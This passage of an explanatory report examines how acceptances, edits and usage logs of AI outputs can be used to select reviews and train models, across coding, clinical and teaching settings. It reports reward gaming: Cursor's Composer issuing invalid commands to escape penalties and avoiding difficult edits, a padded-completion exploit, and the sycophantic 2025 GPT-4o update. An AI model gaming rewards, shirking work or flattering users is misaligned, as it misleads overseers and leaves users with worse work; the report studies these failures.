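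The table applies the rule to four outputs. All the numbers are invented, with t = 0.30 and k = 0.05 per minute.

| Output | P(edit) | Review time | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | 0.38 | 1 minute | 0.35 | Send |
| Short factual answer | 0.45 | 2 minutes | 0.40 | Send |
| Long report | 0.60 | 8 minutes | 0.70 | Skip |
| Mathematical derivation | 0.85 | 10 minutes | 0.80 | Send |

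The report is more likely to need an edit than the email but takes eight times as long to review. On average, the editor would confirm 44% of the three outputs sent.

The rule treats every edit as equally valuable, so it may choose the email that needs a comma over the report that contains a dangerous mistake. A company could address this by replacing the probability of an edit with an estimate of how much harm the review would prevent.

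### Learning the rule during use

A company doesn't know these probabilities in advance, so Mirrokni and colleagues also developed a version that learns them. Outputs arrive in batches. The system estimates each output's chance of needing an edit, then sets k just high enough to stay within the batch's budget. After the reviews, it raises t if the editor confirmed too many outputs and lowers it if they confirmed fewer than the limit allows. It also uses the reviewed outputs to update its estimates.

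The researchers prove that the average confirmation rate can exceed the limit by at most (1 + s)/(sT), where s is the step size for adjusting t and T is the number of batches. With their settings of s = 0.1 and T = 250, this bound is 4.4 percentage points. It holds even if the kinds of output change over time or the estimates are useless.

But it doesn't limit how many necessary edits the system misses, so a system that sent almost nothing to the editor would also satisfy it. The company can't see the misses either, because nobody checks the skipped outputs. If the system wrongly learns that a certain kind of output is safe, it may stop sending that kind to the editor and never get the edits that would correct the mistake. Reviewing a small random sample of skipped outputs would show roughly how many edits were missed, but the published method doesn't include such checks.

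The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. The system could review up to five answers in each batch of ten. The last three columns of the table show the share of necessary edits found by three selection methods: estimates that a small model learned from earlier reviews, direct selection by Llama, and random scores.

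| Question set | Answers needing an edit | Found with learned estimates | Found by Llama | Found with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27% | 78% | 62% | 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47% | 70% | 24% | 40% |
| PopQA | 56% | 41% | 22% | 11% |
| GPQA | 46% | 64% | 31% | 47% |

The learned estimates found the most edits on every set. Llama was surprisingly bad at choosing among its own answers to the MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions, where about 47% and 45% of its selections needed an edit, roughly the same as random selection.

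Part of the learned estimates' advantage may come from repetition. For each set, the researchers drew 2,500 answers, with replacement, from a fixed pool. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so each answer came up about five times, and the system could have learned to recognise answers that the editor had already corrected. A company's outputs would repeat much less.

The experiments also involved no editing. The researchers counted an answer as needing an edit if the benchmark marked it wrong. In a check of 200 answers, a human annotator agreed with these labels 96.5% of the time, but the annotator saw the correct answer and only chose between "confirm as-is" and "needs edit". The check shows that the labels are reasonable acceptance judgements for questions with known answers, but not what people would change if they could edit the answers.

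*ACT as Human* (2025) tested a similar approach to data labelling, in which a model flags suspicious machine-made labels for people to correct. Ideally, the budget would cover exactly as many labels as the machine gets wrong. But the model missed some errors, so that budget left a gap in the performance of systems trained on the labels. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in four of six datasets and reduced it considerably in the other two.

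It is also hard to estimate how much work a review will take. In one experiment, Mirrokni and colleagues used the length of the response as the estimate, which makes sense when most of the work is reading. The number of corrections can be a poor guide to the time a review takes. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of research on correcting image outlines, describes a study in which people could make up to four corrective clicks per round. Rounds with no clicks still took about four seconds, and rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three.

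### Learning which kind of feedback to request

A developer could also ask for a marking on one output and a post-edit on another. In *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) trained a second neural network, called a regulator, to choose among four options for each sentence in a translation system's training. It could request a full correction or a marking of the correct words, let the system train on its own output, or skip the sentence.

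The regulator's reward was the improvement in translation quality divided by the human effort the feedback took plus a small constant. The constant prevents division by zero, since the last two options need no human work. As an invented example, suppose the constant is 1, a correction takes 29 keystrokes and improves the score by 0.03, and a marking takes 3 clicks and improves it by 0.008. The marking then gets twice the reward (0.002 against 0.001), even though the correction improves the score more.

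The regulator learned to mix the feedback types, which gave a better balance of quality and human effort than using one type alone. It also beat a standard method that requests full corrections for the sentences where the system's predictions are most uncertain. A regulator trained on TED talks still worked on literary books, where it did better than training on full corrections alone.

However, the regulator didn't learn which sentences suit which format. Its behaviour resembled an "epsilon-greedy" strategy, which usually takes the option that has worked best so far and sometimes tries another at random, regardless of the sentence. One likely reason is that the researchers measured improvement only after each batch of 32 sentences, so the measurement didn't show which of the regulator's 32 choices had helped. The annotators in the 2020 study didn't settle on a shared way of matching format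 to sentence either.

The experiment also used simulated feedback, derived from existing human translations, and measured effort in typed characters and clicks. This measure probably understates the effort of marking. In the 2020 study, marking reduced the number of actions far more than it reduced the time spent, so a regulator that counted actions would have overestimated the time saved by a factor of about four.

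### When editors change nearly everything

The selection rule depends on some outputs being much more likely to need an edit than others. If editors change almost everything, as the post-editors did in 2020, P(edit) no longer helps the system choose, and outputs differ only in the cost term, which is lowest for short texts. The system would then send the editor the shortest texts first, rather than the worst. It would still look very efficient, because the confirmation rate would be close to zero.

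Over-editing creates a different problem for the theory of learning from edits. Edits made for taste do no harm if they balance out, but some go mostly in one direction, like the Finnish students' habit of deleting pronouns. Under the theory, such a habit counts as a real preference, which is appropriate for a personal writing assistant but less appropriate for a model that many people will use.

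Gao and colleagues had the same trouble with their simulated user. When they asked GPT-4 to edit a response, it always made changes, even if the response already satisfied the hidden preference. So they first asked it whether the response satisfied the preference, and requested an edit only if the answer was no. A company could do the same by asking human editors whether a response is acceptable before letting them edit it, and use their answers to train the selection rule.

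Clear instructions may also help. In a small test, Gao and colleagues gave three people a written preference and told them to leave alone any response that already met it. On average, they left unedited 60% of the responses from the researchers' method and 77% of those from a model given the preference. But they were checking against someone else's stated preference, which leaves less room for personal taste than ordinary editing.

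### When editors keep the draft's mistakes

The minimum chance of reaching the best response, γ, may be tiny for anything longer than a sentence. In Minder and colleagues' study of translated abstracts, the experts corrected 72% of the draft's errors, and each abstract had about 15. If they had an independent 72% chance of correcting each error, they would fix every error in fewer than 1% of abstracts. The theory requires more, because the user has to produce the exact wording of the best response. If γ is close to zero, the theorem for supervised fine-tuning guarantees almost no improvement over the starting model.

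The partial users in the simulation were also more helpful than real editors who miss errors. They skipped preferences at random, so every preference appeared in plenty of training edits, whereas people tend to miss the same errors. For example, supervised fine-tuning on the 13 edited audio descriptions of the origami video would show the model the wrong angle 12 times and the right one once. Preference optimisation should do better, because it trains the model mainly on what editors changed, and the only edit to the angle corrected it. If no editor had noticed the mistake, neither method could have taught the model to correct it.

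Training a model to reduce editing effort could make such mistakes more common. A response with a well-hidden error receives as little editing as a correct one, so training wouldn't discourage the error and might even teach the model to write text in which errors are hard to spot. Edit distance wouldn't reveal this, since it would fall as the errors became harder to notice.

The selection rule has a similar weakness. When an editor overlooks an error and confirms the output, the system records it as correct and lowers its estimate for similar outputs. It then sends fewer of them for review and skips some that another editor might have corrected.

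## Acceptances and edits recorded in everyday use

People who use AI for their own work produce far more acceptances and edits than any company could pay annotators to produce. But they are trying to finish a program, answer a patient or give a student feedback, and accepting the output unedited is usually the quickest way to do that. An unedited output may have been good, or good enough for the purpose, or the person may not have checked it.

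### What a log can and cannot show

A usage log can record whether someone accepted, edited or rejected an output, and whether they changed it later. Even these simple events need careful definitions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines a coding assistant's accept rate as the share of suggestions shown that developers accept by pressing Tab. It counts suggestions that developers dismiss, for example by pressing Escape, separately from those they ignore by typing on. A dismissal is more likely to mean the suggestion annoyed them.

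Logs don't record whether the person read the output, though timing can suggest it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* studied 122 physicians who had access to AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The physicians spent longer reading messages, spent about the same time replying, and sent longer replies. They probably read the drafts, but the timings can't show whether they checked them against the patient's record.

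Logs rarely record why people make edits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians correcting names and drug doses, but also turning paragraphs into bullet lists and moving a patient's surgical history into its own field. An edit count that doesn't recognise moves can make these layout changes look far more serious than correcting a dangerous dose.

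### How much accepted code survives

Early users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw. The accept rate doesn't measure what happens to the code afterwards, so a tool with a low accept rate can still produce code that lasts, or the reverse.

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed 5,831 accepted suggestions from 1,141 developers. The developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. They mostly either kept a suggestion nearly whole or removed it completely, and 21% of first edits were removals. Developers often pressed Tab to accept a suggestion just so they could try the code out.

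That 31% figure may not apply to all accepted code, because the researchers began with 4,110 developers and kept only the suggestions they could trace reliably through later versions of a file.

Many of the edits are also weak evidence about quality. A language model classified 56% of the edited versions as changes to what the code did, 14% as quality improvements, 10% as customisation and 9% as removal. The first category includes adding a new function, even if the original suggestion was correct and the developer was just continuing their work. Developers' intentions are hard to infer from the edits alone. When Liang and colleagues asked leading language models to predict the final code from a developer's first edit, the models tended to change too much and often undid the edit.

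Coding agents, which carry out a whole task instead of completing a line, produce a different kind of record. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Only 59.4% of the agents' code reached a commit, the point at which a developer saves changes to the project's history. Users deleted about 30% of the code, the agents overwrote 8% themselves, and users directly rewrote only about 3%.

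These records contain few post-edits to train on, because users who reject an agent's code usually delete it or ask for another attempt instead of correcting it themselves.

In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say the higher rate may reflect better work by the agents or less checking by users.

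Their security scan favours the second explanation. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for shared work (0.15). However, the two kinds of session may have involved different projects, and in both kinds users still corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

Committed code can still change later. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compared three versions of an assistant and found an average modification rate of at least 60% per committed segment of generated code for each version. But programmers also change good code when a project's needs change, so a figure for how much generated code survives means little without one for human code in the same project. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) re-examines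 an earlier study that compared the two, and concludes that the result depends on how researchers measure survival.

### Training on what developers keep

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described training on both acceptance and survival. Its Tab model suggests a developer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

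0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on other factors, such as the suggestion's size.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so developers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work. Having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore is an improvement, but the higher accept rate doesn't show that the model was more useful in any other way.

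GitHub originally trained Copilot for the highest possible accept rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep. A newer model raised the number of characters kept by 20% and the accept rate by 12%. Rewarding usefulness also led an early version of the model to write long completions padded with comments, until GitHub penalised them.

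Cursor's agent, Composer, also learns from later events. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes collecting users' responses, turning them into rewards and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. In a test on users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

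Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling and changed the reward.

Cursor wanted Tab to hold back, since a developer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug still needs the bug fixed. A survival rate counts only the code an agent writes, so the agent can raise it by avoiding difficult work.

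### Doctors' use of AI drafts

Clinicians seem selective about AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found that they used the drafts 19.4% of the time. Better prompts had raised usage from 12% to 20%. The system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so an unused draft wasn't necessarily a bad one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other pilots also used few drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used before sending them.

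The data on visit notes are more detailed, because one hospital system collected both edits and error reports. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied 31 physicians who used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and the physicians checked 356 drafts for errors.

| Measure | Result |
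|---|---|
| Notes left completely unedited | 143 of 960 (14.9%) |
| Words changed in a typical note | 9.0% |
| Drafts with no quality concerns | 242 of 356 (68%) |
| Drafts with an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected | 19 of 356 (5.3%) |

Physicians found nothing of concern in two-thirds of the drafts they checked, but left only about one note in seven unedited. They must have edited many notes that contained none of the kinds of error the survey asked about. The editing data covered only some of the physicians and notes, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

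Some of the 143 unedited notes may also have contained serious errors. If they had the same error rate as the drafts that physicians checked, about eight of them did. The number could be close to zero if physicians read every note carefully and left only the sound ones unedited. Taylor and colleagues didn't report how many of the notes with serious errors went unedited, so the number can't be determined from their results.

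Individual habits matter here as much as they did among translators. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Some of this may come from specialty, since the typical otolaryngology note had 34% of its words changed and the typical family practice note only 8%.

### Teachers' revisions to AI feedback

Teachers accepted AI drafts much more often. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 pieces of feedback that a language model wrote on students' short answers. The 117 teachers who reviewed them sent 77.8% unchanged.

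The drafts averaged only 43 words, so teachers had less to disagree with than they would in a clinical note. The teachers had also already told the system whether each answer was correct, partly correct or wrong, so the most important judgement in the feedback was their own. The high acceptance rate therefore partly reflects how well the model explained the teacher's decision.

When teachers revised a draft, they often simplified it, and the average length of the edited drafts fell from 48 words to 41. Teachers tended to replace explanations and study strategies with a brief statement of what was right or wrong. This may have made the feedback easier to follow or removed something the student needed. The study can't show which, because it didn't measure what students learned.

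Nearly half of the teachers (57 of 117) never edited a draft, while the most active tenth revised about two-thirds of theirs. Teachers who reviewed only a few drafts may not have seen one that needed changing. Even so, a developer who pooled all the acceptances would mix decisions from people who edit readily with decisions from people who may never edit.

The text of a draft helped predict whether a teacher would change it, which it shouldn't have done if acceptance depended entirely on the teacher's habits. Given one edited and one unedited draft from teachers it hadn't seen, the best model gave the edited draft the higher risk score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% interval ran from 54% to 77%, so the true figure could be only slightly better than chance.

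Interviews can reveal reasons that a log doesn't record. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants on a large undergraduate course rarely asked the system for a second version of its feedback because the first was typically "good enough". They preferred to make a small change themselves, such as adding a hint. They could see how to improve the feedback but didn't think a new draft was worth the trouble.

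### The 2025 ChatGPT update

Chatbot users choose whether to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so these ratings at least show that someone reacted to the response, but they can still reward the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

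According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, and the company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

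This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may have contributed to the problem without being its main cause.

The company's checks had a related weakness. Before the full release, it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. The users seemed to like the new one. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test as well, so good test results do little to rule out a flattering model.

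Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems even when the user data looked good.

### What users' written corrections add

Chatbot users often explain in their next message what was wrong with a response. Researchers disagree about how useful these messages are. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) extracted feedback from two large collections of conversations and tested whether its content could improve a model. The content helped with short questions written for a benchmark but not with longer, more complex ones.

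Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful but automatic evaluation hides the benefit. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had another model insert errors. For example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without simulated user feedback.

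The table shows how often they fixed the inserted error. Its rows correspond roughly to a rejection, a marking with an explanation, and a correction.

| What the "user" told the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More specific feedback helped both models more. But the stronger model found most of the errors by reviewing its own work, so the paper's title is an overstatement. The user contributed the last nine percentage points, and an even stronger model might need less help with such errors.

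Real feedback made a larger difference. In 1,000 examples from actual conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. This comparison is less convincing than the one with inserted errors, because the test was whether the new answer addressed the user's complaint, which favors a model that was given the complaint. Users can also be wrong. The automatic judge agreed only weakly with a human annotator, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

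Still, some complaints contain information that no model could work out by reviewing its answer, such as what the user meant by an ambiguous request. The researchers excluded feedback that reflected only one person's wishes, such as asking for a pasta recipe to be vegan. This made sense for their question, but it removed just over half of the real feedback, including some of the messages a personal assistant would need most.

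Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a strong language model choose the better of two revised answers, in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose correctly 55% of the time with inserted errors and 34% of the time with real complaints. It seemed to put too much weight on style. A developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that users' corrections were useless, which may partly explain the earlier disappointing results. These experiments only revised individual answers, so they don't show how much a model would gain from training on the corrections.

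### Telling good, good enough and unchecked apart

When a user accepts an output without editing it, the log entry is the same whether the output was good, it was only good enough, or the user didn't check it. Researchers can separate these cases by deliberately adding errors to some outputs or by having other people review the accepted outputs later.

| Why the person made no edit | If the output contained a planted serious error | What later reviewers would find |
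|---|---|---|
| It was good | The person would usually fix it | Nothing worth changing |
| It was good enough | The person would usually fix it | Minor faults |
| They didn't check | The person would leave it in | As many faults as in drafts nobody had reviewed |

Planted errors, which translation researchers have used to test highlights, measure how closely people check. If doctors catch 60% of the planted errors and 5% of ordinary drafts contain a similar error, about 2% of the final texts would still contain one. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, because people will catch more of them. Planted errors should not reach real patients, so this design needs a simulation or a system that removes any that doctors miss before the message is sent.

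Later review can separate good text from text that is only good enough, provided the reviewers don't know which texts anyone has edited. Planted errors can't, because people in both cases were paying attention. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) used this kind of blind review in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians rated all the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

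| | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and correct. The raters saw each AI draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have recognised it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited and unedited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness. So a physician who accepted a typical draft unchanged would have lost little in quality.

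But averages can hide a rare, serious error. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed the error, but the least experienced left it in. All six had written up the same case by hand at least an hour earlier, so physicians seeing the details for the first time might miss such an error more often.

A hospital could run a simpler version of this check on its own records by comparing the rate of serious errors in notes that physicians left unedited with the rate in a random sample of drafts. If the rates were equal, a lack of edits would not be evidence that a note was safe. Taylor and colleagues say their hospital is now looking at how the vendor's editing data relate to physicians' quality ratings.

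Another design records what people think before they see the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then again with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Because the researchers had the first answers, they could tell whether a physician who agreed with the model already held that view or had switched to it.

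The physicians also judged whether the sources cited by the model supported its answer. When the model was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if they saw no supporting source and 77% if they saw one. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if they saw no supporting source but only 35% if they saw one. So people can look at the evidence and still accept a wrong answer, and a log would record that acceptance the same way as one made without checking. But the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.
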